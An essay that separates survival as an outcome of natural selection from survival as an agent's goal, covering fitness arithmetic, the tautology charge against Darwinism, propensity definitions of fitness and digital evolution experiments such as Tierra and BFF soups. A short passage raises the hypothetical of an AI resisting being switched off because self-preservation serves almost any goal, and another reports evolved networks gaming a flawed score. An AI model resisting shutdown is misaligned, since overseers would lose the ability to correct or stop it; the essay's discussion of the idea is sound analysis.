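# Survival as an outcome of selection and survival as an agent's goal

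## What natural selection explains and what a goal does

Natural selection is a change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Biologists can use it to explain structures as intricate as the vertebrate eye without supposing that anyone planned them. A goal is an outcome that an agent (a person, an animal, possibly a machine) acts to bring about.

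Survival can be an outcome of natural selection or a goal that an agent pursues. Biologists explain why certain kinds of organism exist today by pointing out that their ancestors survived and bred while others did not. A person who runs from a burning house, by contrast, is trying to survive. People discussing evolution, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), often move from the first sense to the second without comment, so that "only the survivors are left" becomes "survival is what everything is after" or "survival is the natural objective to give a machine". Whether that step is sound depends on what selection explains and what a goal adds.

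### The conditions for selection

Biologists usually teach natural selection as a short recipe. The best-known version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published several wordings from 1970 onwards. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works mainly from the wording of 1980, which has three parts:

- **Variation.** Members of a species differ in their bodies or behaviour.
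- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

When all three conditions hold for some trait, the population will normally change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They therefore leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too, and over many generations long legs spread. The wolves may well want the prey, but the three conditions don't require any wolf to want long-legged descendants.

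Survival alone matters less in natural selection than the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which nobody reproduces and individuals of type B die of disease faster than individuals of type A. The mix of types changes, but he is inclined to count this culling as only one part of natural selection, since nothing passes to a new generation. In another of his cases, every individual splits into two offspring of its own type, A individuals after one day and B individuals after two. The A's take over even though they live half as long, because their number doubles daily while the number of B's grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 A's and 32 B's after ten days.

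So it matters what "survivor" refers to. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter from an online biology textbook, explains that individuals are temporary and that sexual reproduction breaks up the particular combination of genes each one carries. An allele, one of the alternative versions of a gene, can last. An organism can die young and childless while copies of its alleles spread through its relatives.

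### Two types and fifty steps

A small calculation shows how little the process requires. Take a population with equal numbers of two types. On average each A leaves 1.1 copies of itself in the next step, and each B leaves 1.0. These numbers are the types' fitness, in the sense of the success one should expect of them; biologists also use the word for the success they actually have. The share of A then changes by a simple rule:

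new share of A = old share of A × (fitness of A ÷ mean fitness)

Mean fitness is the average over the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. At the start it is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.05, so after one step A has 0.5 × 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 52.4 per cent. With 100 of each type at the outset, repeating the rule gives these figures:

| Step | Number of A | Number of B | Share of A |
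|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 52.4% |
| 10 | 259 | 100 | 72.2% |
| 20 | 673 | 100 | 87.1% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 100 | 94.6% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 100 | 99.2% |

The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, so after 50 steps it is 1.1 to the power 50, or about 117 to 1. This happens even though neither type wants anything. B has not shrunk, and is rare only relative to the much larger number of A.

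Only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects the shares, as LibreTexts notes. If both fitnesses were halved, to 0.55 and 0.50, A's share would rise along exactly the same path for as long as any individuals remained, but both types would be dying out. A type can therefore increase its share and still go extinct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection is a process aimed at survival.

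The same arithmetic works on real populations. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a laboratory strain of simian immunodeficiency virus. After twelve weeks, researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug, and the amount of virus in its blood fell. A drug-resistant mutant then spread. It was undetectable in week 13, made up about 65 per cent of the virus by week 16, and had replaced the original strain by week 20. If the mutant began as a single copy among 150,000 at about the start of treatment, and the virus went through one generation a day, the rule implies that the original strain left only about 64 per cent as many copies per day as the mutant did. A doctor could act on this information about the virus, but the virus itself could not.

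The model ignores chance, which can eliminate a fitter type from a finite population while that type is still rare. It also assumes that offspring are the same type as their parents, but in sexual species, parents with the fittest combination of alleles may not pass it to all their offspring. LibreTexts reports an experiment in which researchers put young stickleback fish into freshwater ponds. Fish with one allele for heavy armour and one for light went from 23 per cent of the juveniles to 53 per cent of the adults, well ahead of fish with two copies of either allele. Yet when two such fish mate, on average only half their young have the favoured combination, so it cannot spread to the whole population.

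### What a goal does

Suppose a machine can copy itself by either of two methods, one yielding 1.1 copies per step and the other 1.0, and its builder has given it the goal of having many copies. It compares the two forecasts and picks the better method before making any copies. To do this, the machine must be able to predict results and rank them, but it doesn't need a population of rival machines or a wait of fifty steps. Decision theorists express this as a formula: for each option, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add the products, and choose the option with the highest total.

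Because the ranking comes first, a goal can guide behaviour even when the agent fails. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) mentions a salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up. The goal still explains the salmon's behaviour, although the end state will never occur. Selection has no counterpart to this error, because it consists only of some variants leaving more copies than others.

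Three terms help distinguish survival as an outcome from survival as a goal. A *descriptive claim*, like those in the table above, states what persists and why, without directing anyone's choices. A *generative goal* is one that an agent represents or has built into it, and that produces the agent's behaviour by ranking its options. An *as-if goal* is one that an observer can ascribe to something afterwards, although nothing inside that thing represents the goal. Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* takes the example of cactus spines from Okasha's 2018 book of the same name. It is convenient for a biologist to treat the cactus as an agent trying to survive and the spines as its strategy against grazing animals, even though the cactus has no plan.

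It is not always obvious which sort of goal an animal has. Okasha discusses a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which experimenters train a rat to press a lever for a reward, then use conditioning to make the reward worthless to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. If it stops, the value of the outcome was helping to control its behaviour. Dickinson also requires that the animal learn when a reward comes to depend on a different action, and argues that rats meet both requirements. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict, and doubts that any fully explicit behavioural test will settle every case. Some cases are clear, though. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists sometimes explain this by saying the bees "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks the bee's nervous system is too simple for that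 to be literally true, and that the "goal" is shorthand for the behaviour's evolutionary function.

Okasha thinks biologists can keep the shorthand of talking about an organism's goal, because it captures how most of the organism's traits contribute to the same overall result, its reproductive success. The shorthand misleads when an organism's behaviour doesn't contribute to that result. For example, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. This helps the fluke complete its life cycle and does nothing for the ant. It is also a mistake to treat selection itself as the agent. Okasha holds that evolution has no goal, though some of its products do. Wilson reports that Okasha, in the 2018 book, also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness.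 Saying that "evolution is trying to maximise fitness" can therefore misdescribe what selection does, as well as wrongly giving evolution a goal.

### Why is it here, and what will it do next?

Two questions about any organism or machine are easy to run together: "why is this thing here?" and "what will it do next?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes how mid-twentieth-century theorists pulled them apart. They explained an animal's purposeful activity by mechanisms inside it, such as feedback that corrects its course, and they explained the existence of animals with such mechanisms by natural selection. The philosopher Larry Wright's well-known definition of a function deals with existence: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood. (Strictly,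 selection explains why hearts are common. Philosophers still disagree over whether it also explains why a given individual has one.)

One of Wright's examples shows how a behavior's goal can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experiments with lamps can establish, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha corrects the biology, since the advantage probably lies in avoiding predators, but the goal still differs from the function. Avoiding predators explains why plankton move this way, while the light is a better guide to where they will go next. Under an artificial lamp, the movement that keeps the light constant may not be the one that avoids predators, and a forecast based on predators would then be wrong.

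In the wild, the same explanation would often lead to the right prediction. Light and predators have occurred together for a very long time, and while they still do, a biologist who knows what a behaviour evolved for has a fair idea of when it will occur. The reason a behaviour evolved is therefore evidence about what the animal will do next, but that evidence weakens as conditions depart from those in which the behaviour was selected.

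The same point applies to breeding and engineering. A pigeon fancier who wants birds with large tails has a generative goal and ranks the birds by it, but the birds do not acquire an interest in tails. Engineers who breed computer programs similarly use a *fitness function*, a rule that scores each candidate and determines which ones the system copies. Unlike fitness in biology, which researchers estimate from what organisms do, this rule exists before the run begins and expresses what the engineer wants. One has to examine the winning programs to find out whether they contain any representation of that goal.

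An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. Survival can be either. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* gives the usual example of an AI with a mundane terminal goal, such as making paperclips or forecasting the weather. Such a system might still come to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue its goal while it is off.

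### Three claims

With these terms in place, a common argument about survival divides into three claims:

1. "Survivors survive" is trivially true.
2. It therefore gives no agent an objective.
3. An agent whose designers make survival its objective becomes dangerously single-minded.

People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but they are independent. Someone might deny that the principle is trivial, arguing that "the fittest tend to survive" is a substantial claim when fitness means good prospects. That dispute has a long history, but even a substantial principle would not give anyone an objective. The forecast about the drug-resistant virus was far from trivial, yet it contained no instruction for the virus. The word "therefore" in claim 2 is a little misleading, because the principle sets no objective by virtue of being descriptive, and that would be true even if it were a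 surprising discovery.

We can accept that natural selection leaves behind the organisms that survive and reproduce without concluding that survival is their goal. *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the apparent goals of animals, such as eating or attracting a mate, as derived from an underlying process of self-perpetuation, because an organism that puts anything else first will disappear before it can achieve it. This has some force as an explanation of which organisms remain, although it is too strong as stated, since many animals shorten their lives by breeding. It needs a further argument to show that the remaining organisms pursue self-perpetuation, since plankton, for example, have persisted by following light.

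Claim 3 is about a machine that somebody builds. Its truth depends on how such a machine learns and what threatens it, which the logic of "survivors survive" cannot settle. Evidence for claim 3 also would not show that the danger arises only when survival is a terminal goal. *The Selfish Machine* describes the view, which it attributes to Stephen Omohundro and others, that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems could acquire it without natural selection. If so, a machine built to survive and a machine built to make paperclips might both resist being switched off, and the case against the survival machine would have to rest on some other difference between them.

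## The phrase "survival of the fittest" and the charge that it is a tautology

Critics of Darwin have argued that his theory amounts to "survivors survive". They usually target the phrase "survival of the fittest". The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined it in *Principles of Biology* (1864), after reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, as a more mechanical way of describing natural selection.

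In a letter of July 1866, Wallace urged Darwin to adopt Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". He said readers took the word "selection" to mean that nature chooses, and that Spencer's phrase would prevent the mistake. Darwin agreed within days, though he complained that the phrase could not be used as a noun governing a verb. He used it in a book on domesticated animals and plants in 1868, and in the fifth edition of the *Origin* in 1869. By "fittest" he meant better suited to the local environment, which need not mean stronger or healthier.

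Wallace favoured the phrase because it removed the suggestion of an agent with a purpose. But it leaves out reproduction and heredity, and it raises the question of how anyone can tell which organisms are the fittest except by seeing which ones survive.

### Popper, Bethell and a partial recantation

A tautology is a statement that is true because of what its words mean, such as "all tables are tables". No observation could contradict it, and it explains nothing. The biologist C. H. Waddington wrote in 1960 that natural selection "turns out on closer inspection to be a tautology", but he did not consider this a defect. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, considered it more of a problem. He complained in *Objective Knowledge* that "we have no other criterion of fitness than survival" (quoted in Leavitt, *Survival of the Fittest*).

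Popper developed the point in 1974 with an example about Mars, which Dolbeault (2024) discusses in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* If we found exactly three species of bacteria there, he argued, Darwinists would say that only these three were well enough adjusted to survive, and they would say the same if there were one species or none. Popper concluded that the theory does not really predict the variety of life. He called it a "metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework that is very hard to test but helps scientists choose problems and judge solutions. He never doubted that living species had evolved, and he thought natural selection a better explanation than its rivals.

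The journalist Tom Bethell brought the charge to a wider public in "Darwin's Mistake", a 1976 article in *Harper's*. *Doubts about Darwin*, a 1979 letter to the British weekly *The Spectator*, states the charge briefly: "Darwin proposed no independent criterion of fitness", so his theory reduces to the assertion that some organisms leave more offspring than others. The next month, a reader objected to Bethell in *The Spectator* that the slogan had never adequately summarized natural selection, whatever Darwin thought of it.

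By then Popper had announced a "recantation". In a 1978 paper, excerpted in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010), he wrote that he had changed his mind about whether the theory was testable. He thought severe tests were hard to find, but that biologists could watch selection happening in some cases, such as the darkening of moths in industrial areas. He also noted that Waddington had credited natural selection with enormous explanatory power, which no tautology can have.

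Dolbeault argues that Popper retracted less than people usually suppose. The theory Popper now called testable was a narrow one that left out sexual selection, the spread of traits such as the peacock's tail because mates prefer them. Known cases of sexual selection refute that narrow theory as a full account of evolution. Biologists today hold a broader theory that includes sexual selection, and Popper still thought the broader theory hard to test. His recantation is therefore weak evidence against the charge, which has to be judged on its logic.

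### When the charge succeeds

Suppose a biologist defines an organism's fitness as the number of offspring it actually leaves, and then states the principle that fitter organisms leave more offspring. The principle becomes empty in three steps:

1. The principle states that if A is fitter than B, A leaves more offspring than B.
2. By definition, "A is fitter than B" means "A leaves more offspring than B".
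3. The principle therefore states that if A leaves more offspring than B, A leaves more offspring than B.

No evidence could count against this, and it doesn't explain why A succeeded. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in ways that invite the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites Waddington's 1968 definition of the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

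The same difficulty can arise with real data. In the infected macaque, the estimate of the two viral strains' relative fitness came from how fast the drug-resistant mutant spread. A researcher can use that estimate to forecast what the two strains will do next, but not to explain the spread from which it was calculated. Explaining that spread requires knowing that the mutation protects the virus from the drug.

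The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered the tautology charge in *Darwin's Untimely Burial*, his reply to Bethell. As Leavitt reports it, Gould's idea was that an engineer could recognise some designs as better without counting offspring. Leavitt doubts that this answers the charge. An engineer might say that long legs make cheetahs faster and therefore fitter. If long-legged cheetahs raised fewer young, biologists would suppose that long legs break easily, or that mates dislike them, and would keep the principle that the fittest leave the most offspring.

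Leavitt is right about the general principle, but accepts that the specific claim about legs is an ordinary hypothesis that observation could refute. The tautology charge is therefore strongest against the general principle and much weaker against claims about what makes a particular kind of animal successful in a particular place.

### Fitness as a propensity

The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave what became the standard reply in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They argued that defining fitness by actual offspring makes explanations empty and also misjudges how fit organisms are. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, lightning kills one of two identical twins standing together in a forest, and the other later has children. Counting actual offspring makes the survivor far fitter, although nothing about the twins themselves accounts for the difference.

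Mills and Beatty also imagined two butterflies that differ only in their markings. One is camouflaged from the species' main predator, and the other is conspicuous. If the conspicuous butterfly happens to leave more offspring, the definition makes it the fitter of the two, and a biologist can no longer say that the better-equipped butterfly was unlucky.

Mills and Beatty answered the charge by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency that a thing can have without ever showing it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In the same way, an organism's fitness is its ability to survive and reproduce in a given environment, whether or not it succeeds. They measured this ability by the expected number of offspring. Decision theorists use the same kind of probability-weighted sum to rank options, but fitness doesn't require an agent.

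Suppose the camouflaged butterfly has a 60 per cent chance of living to lay 100 eggs, and the conspicuous one has a 30 per cent chance. Their fitnesses are then 60 and 30 eggs. The conspicuous butterfly leaves more eggs only if it lives and the other dies. If their fates are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. Under the new definition, the fitter butterfly can leave fewer offspring through bad luck, which would have been a contradiction under the old one. The principle of natural selection also becomes the claim that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring.

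*Fitness as a function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. This is a fair objection to anyone who explains survival only by saying "it was fitter". But the propensity we call fitness depends on physical facts about the organism and its surroundings, and a biologist can identify them. For the butterflies, the explanation is that a predator finds one colour harder to see.

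Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that evolutionary theory leaves open whether the twins are equally fit, because it is fundamentally about the fitness of traits. This suits the way biologists work. They can compare many carriers of one trait with many carriers of another, and accidents unrelated to the trait tend to even out.

In the 1950s the British biologist Bernard Kettlewell tested a prediction about which peppered moths would survive better. Dark moths had become common in industrial areas of England, where soot had blackened the trees. Kettlewell suspected that birds were eating whichever moths stood out against the bark, so he expected dark moths to survive better in sooty woods and pale moths in clean ones. He released marked moths of both colours and trapped the survivors over the following nights. In a polluted wood near Birmingham he recaptured about 28 per cent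 of the dark moths and 13 per cent of the pale ones. In a clean wood in Dorset he recaptured about 6 per cent of the dark moths and 13 per cent of the pale ones.

This test could have failed, because anyone can judge how well a moth matches the bark before counting survivors, and the recapture rates might have been equal, or higher for the conspicuous moths. Critics later objected that Kettlewell had released too many moths in one place and had put them where they seldom rest. To avoid these faults, the geneticist Michael Majerus began a larger experiment near Cambridge in 2001. By then the air was clean, and he too found that birds ate more of the dark moths. Both experiments measured survival over short periods rather than lifetime offspring, so they test one important part of a moth's fitness.

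### Two offspring a year, or one and then three

Two organisms can have the same expected number of offspring and very different prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Organism *a* has two offspring every year. Organism *b* has one in odd-numbered years and three in even-numbered years. Both average two. If each parent dies after reproducing, and the offspring follow the same pattern, their descendants multiply as follows:

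| Years | Descendants of *a* | Descendants of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 27 |
| 8 | 256 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 243 |

(The Encyclopedia gives 512 for *a*, the figure after nine years.) The gap arises because growth compounds. Over two years, *a*'s line grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and *b*'s by a factor of 1 × 3 = 3. A steady growth factor of only about 1.73 a year would match *b*. The definition must therefore account for how much the number of offspring varies, as well as its average.

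An organism with a 40 per cent chance of ten offspring and a 60 per cent chance of none has an expected number of four. That is more than a rival that always has three, but the rival leaves more offspring 60 per cent of the time. Where average reproduction is low, selection sometimes favours more variable numbers of offspring. Later generations also complicate the comparison. A bird that hatches too many chicks to feed may lose them all and end up with fewer descendants than a bird that hatched fewer. By 1989 Beatty and Mills, who was now publishing as Susan Finsen, had become critics of the view they had championed. According to Sober's *Two Faces of Fitness* (2001), one of their questions was why fitness should be about a single generation.

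Brandon dealt with such cases by adding a correction to the definition:

fitness = expected number of offspring − *f*(E, σ²)

Here E is the environment, σ² is the variance in the number of offspring, and *f* is a function that biologists can specify only once they know the details of the case. For organism *b*, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. Subtracting the variance divided by twice the mean gives 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, close to the true growth factor of 1.73. Other cases may need a different function or more terms, such as one for how lopsided the distribution of offspring is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list of terms probably has no end, because every successful way of reproducing prompts competitors to evolve a counter-strategy. If so, Brandon's formula is a template for indefinitely many measures of fitness rather than a definition of it.

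The tautology would return if a biologist filled in *f* by checking which organism had left more descendants. But the correction for organism *b* followed from the fact that growth multiplies, which a biologist can work out before counting any descendants. The open-ended term is therefore a bigger problem for the hope of a single general law of selection than for the testability of claims about particular populations.

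Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single definition in 2013 that is meant to avoid the patching. They consider every possible line of descent from an organism over an unlimited number of generations. In simplified notation:

fitness = exp[ limit, as *t* grows, of (1/*t*) × Σ Pr(ω) × ln *N*(ω, *t*) ]

Each ω is a possible line of descent, Pr(ω) is its probability, and *N*(ω, *t*) is the number of descendants it contains after *t* generations. For Brandon's example, the formula correctly gives 2 for *a* and about 1.73 for *b*. It also ranks an organism that always has one offspring above one that has an even chance of none or two. Both average one, but the second organism's line is virtually certain to die out eventually. The definition assumes, among other things, that population sizes do not fluctuate chaotically. The Encyclopedia considers it promising for individual organisms but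 leaves open whether it also captures the fitness of traits.

### A summary of change or a cause of it

Even with a satisfactory formula for fitness, philosophers disagree about whether fitness causes anything. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) distinguish "vernacular fitness", an organism's overall competitive advantage from its heritable traits, from "predictive fitness", the expected growth rate that population geneticists put into their equations. They say that predictive fitness does not cause evolution, just as the expected return on an investment does not cause its growth.

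They illustrate this with an account that holds $100 in a fund growing at 6 per cent a year and $100 in a fund growing at 2 per cent. At first the whole account grows at 4 per cent. By the start of the fortieth year it holds about $970 in the faster fund and $216 in the slower one, and is growing at about 5.3 per cent. The faster fund now makes up most of the account, but no separate force of selection moved the money. Natural selection, on their view, is likewise a running total of many births and deaths, each with its own causes.

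Matthen and Ariew argued against Sober's earlier proposal that selection is one of several forces that act on a population and add up as forces do in Newton's physics. They reply that the advantages of different traits have no common unit. If a species resists malaria, cares for its young, and is weak but quick, no general rule combines these traits into one number, so biologists have to estimate fitness by measuring how the population changes. They also do not think that drift, which is change due to chance, is a further force. When someone tosses a fair coin four times, the same set-up explains a result of two heads and a result of four heads, and no additional force produces the rarer one.

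Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg defended a causal reading in 2004. They hold that fitness is fundamentally a comparison between two individuals, one of which copes better with its environment. Without such comparisons, they argue, biologists could not tell selection from drift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of this argument, past counts suggest that the fitnesses of two populations are in the ratio 7 to 3, but in the latest generation they leave equal numbers of offspring. This might be drift, or the ratio might have been wrong from the start. If earlier counts are the only evidence of fitness, biologists have to ask whether drift produced those counts too, and then the ones before them. They can stop the regress by finding out directly how well the organisms deal with the problems they face, for example by checking which moths birds can see.

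One organism has greater "ecological fitness" than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" of their environment. The Encyclopedia acknowledges that "design problem" is vague, and that if the problem always turns out to be leaving more descendants, the definition may only hide the original circularity.

The two sides disagree less about the moths than their slogans suggest. Kettlewell's results reversed when the background changed, which is good evidence that being hard to see helped moths survive. Matthen and Ariew can accept this because they allow causes at the level of individual moths and birds. They object to treating the population's growth rate as an additional cause.

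Fitness is no one's goal, whether it summarises change or causes it. If it is a summary, biologists calculate it from births and deaths that would have happened anyway. If it is a cause, it acts as a magnet's structure does when it makes iron filings move, without any aim. Talk of organisms "solving design problems" treats them as if they had a goal.

Bouchard later defined fitness in terms closer to survival itself, because reproduction is hard to count in some living systems, such as colonies in which termites and fungi depend on each other. He proposed that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a given length of time. On this view, reproduction is one powerful means of persisting. This definition makes "survival of the fittest" more literal than it was for Darwin, but it still describes lineages, which do not rank options.

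### The truism inside the theory

The first claim in the argument about survival, that "survivors survive", is trivially true. The principle of natural selection is also trivially true when fitness means actual offspring, but that principle is only one part of Darwin's theory, so the theory as a whole is not trivial. Leavitt restates the theory without the word "fitness", in terms close to Lewontin's three conditions. If these conditions hold, it follows largely from logic that populations will come to resemble their more successful members, but the conditions are claims about the world that might have been false.

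Even those claims are not enough, as the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher showed. Matthen and Ariew use his argument to add to the usual answer to the tautology charge. Darwin thought that offspring blend their parents' traits. If each offspring were simply the average of two parents who had paired at random, half of the variation in a population would disappear every generation, and less than a thousandth would remain after ten. Selection would soon have very little variation to act on, unless new variation arose at an implausible rate. Parents in fact pass on genes unblended, which prevents this loss. The modern theory therefore depends on a discovery about heredity that does not follow from the meaning of "fittest".

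Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 6* (2009) accepts that the bare principle is a tautology even when fitness means expected success, but says this doesn't matter. Scientific models often contain statements that are true by definition. The empirical content comes from applying a model to a particular population, and the application can fail. For example, a trait may have become common without being selected for, either by chance or because its gene sits close to another gene that selection favours.

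No goal follows from either the truism or the testable theory. Survivors will survive whatever an agent does, so the truism gives no reason to choose one action over another. The testable theory is far more informative, and a moth breeder could use it to predict which colour will do better in which wood. But a breeder who wants more dark moths and one who wants to be rid of them can use the same forecast, so the aim has to come from the breeder.

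## Digital organisms evolved with and without a written fitness function

In digital evolution, programs or simulated creatures multiply with small random errors, and some leave more copies than others. Researchers can read the code of every organism. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, describes two ways of running it. A researcher can write a fitness function that scores each organism, then breed from the high scorers. Or, in *implicit selection*, the researcher can leave out the score and let programs compete for memory and processor time, so that whatever gets copied becomes common.

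### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known system without a score around 1990, and called it Tierra, the Spanish for Earth. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, its world is a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. He started each run with a single program, the "ancestor", which he had written by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself:

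1. It searches the memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls a copying routine, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy gets a simulated processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

A "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the real processor. Once programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a "reaper" starts killing them from the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, so the risk of death generally rises with age, but a program also moves up one place whenever an instruction it executes produces an error. Random bit flips create variation among the programs.

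Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. A flip in one instruction turns the first pattern into the second, so the mutant measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring, the parasite, has no copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. When the parasite calls for a copying routine, the system finds the nearest one, inside a neighbour, and that routine copies the parasite.

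Some programs of 79 instructions were then resistant to these parasites, and some parasites of 51 instructions evaded this resistance. Next, "hyper-parasites" evolved. When a parasite's processor ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the processor then copied the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could copy themselves only when similar programs were next to them in memory, and cheats as short as 27 instructions exploited this dependence.

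Ray had not written any of these relationships into the system. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined only the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' universe. This slightly understates his own role, because the reaper's queue penalises errors and the slicer has a setting that determines whether selection favours small programs, large ones or neither. Tierra has no written fitness function, but much of the selection results from its written rules about which programs get processor time and which die.

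### Copying programs from random code

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such hand-made replicators with experiments in which self-copying arises unaided. *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, mostly at Google, reports the largest of these experiments. The team filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can take 256 values, but only ten of these are instructions in the team's programming language, BFF. The instructions move one of two pointers, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop. A random string therefore contains two or three instructions on average, and the rest of its bytes do nothing.

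In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string as a single program, then splits it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Since code and data occupy the same string, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The number of programs never changes, so every new copy replaces an existing program.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Compressing the soup revealed a takeover, because many copies of one string compress well and random bytes hardly compress. One replicator copied itself into its neighbour backwards, and the copy worked because the code was a short palindrome.

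To test whether replicators were present by chance at the start, the team ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over three of them. When the team planted one working replicator in each soup, replicators took over 22 per cent of the soups in the same time. A working replicator is therefore easily lost, for example when the program joined on its left overwrites it. In further runs, the team switched off random mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings in advance, and takeovers still occurred about half the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

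Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every soup changed over to replicators within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the experiments produced no replicator, even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they planted one, however, its copies often took over the soup quickly.

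A follow-up by some of the same researchers corrects part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs individually. It runs a program next to random partners for five generations, repeats this along several separate lines, and counts how many of the 64 bytes survive in place. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. The detector allowed them to time the first replicator separately from any takeover, and to compare the soup with simply generating random strings:

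| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, using the byte frequencies that the soup's programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

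The soup needed about 53 times as many programs as the last method. Knierim and colleagues put the ratio at about 25, which is the figure you get by counting the soup's interactions, each of which produces two programs to test. They conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators.

In their results, random mutation beats the soup only when someone who understands the language chooses the mixture of bytes. When they altered only 1 per cent of the bytes at a time, which is close to the soup's own rate of change, mutation with all byte values equally likely needed 440 million programs. Mutation with the soup's own byte frequencies needed 19 million, and the designed mixture of instructions and other bytes that included 64 needed fewer than a million.

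The correction also separates the appearance of the first replicator from its spread through the soup, which the 2024 experiments had measured together. A random search with no selection can produce the first replicator, but its copies can spread only if programs interact. Selection thus explains how replicators fill a soup, but not where the first one came from. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that built long strings out of pieces copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over.

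None of these programs needs a goal. The palindrome runs a loop that copies one byte after another. It does not count its copies, predict how many it will have or choose between ways of making more.

### Breeding for a score

Other researchers do write a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who wanted to evolve small neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They repeatedly presented objects to a network and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They also changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that networks could not inherit the answer.

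The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always presented food and poison in alternation, so a network could get a high score by eating after a punishment and abstaining after a reward. The procedure selected for high scores on this alternating sequence, even though the researchers wanted the networks to learn about objects. Randomising the order solved the problem.

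In that case, a flaw in the test meant that the score didn't measure what the researchers wanted. Even when a test works perfectly, the score may not describe what is inside an organism. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses simulated creatures bred to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures with perfect scores. An observer can truthfully say that such a creature "tries to catch small blocks", because the experimenters selected for that behavior.

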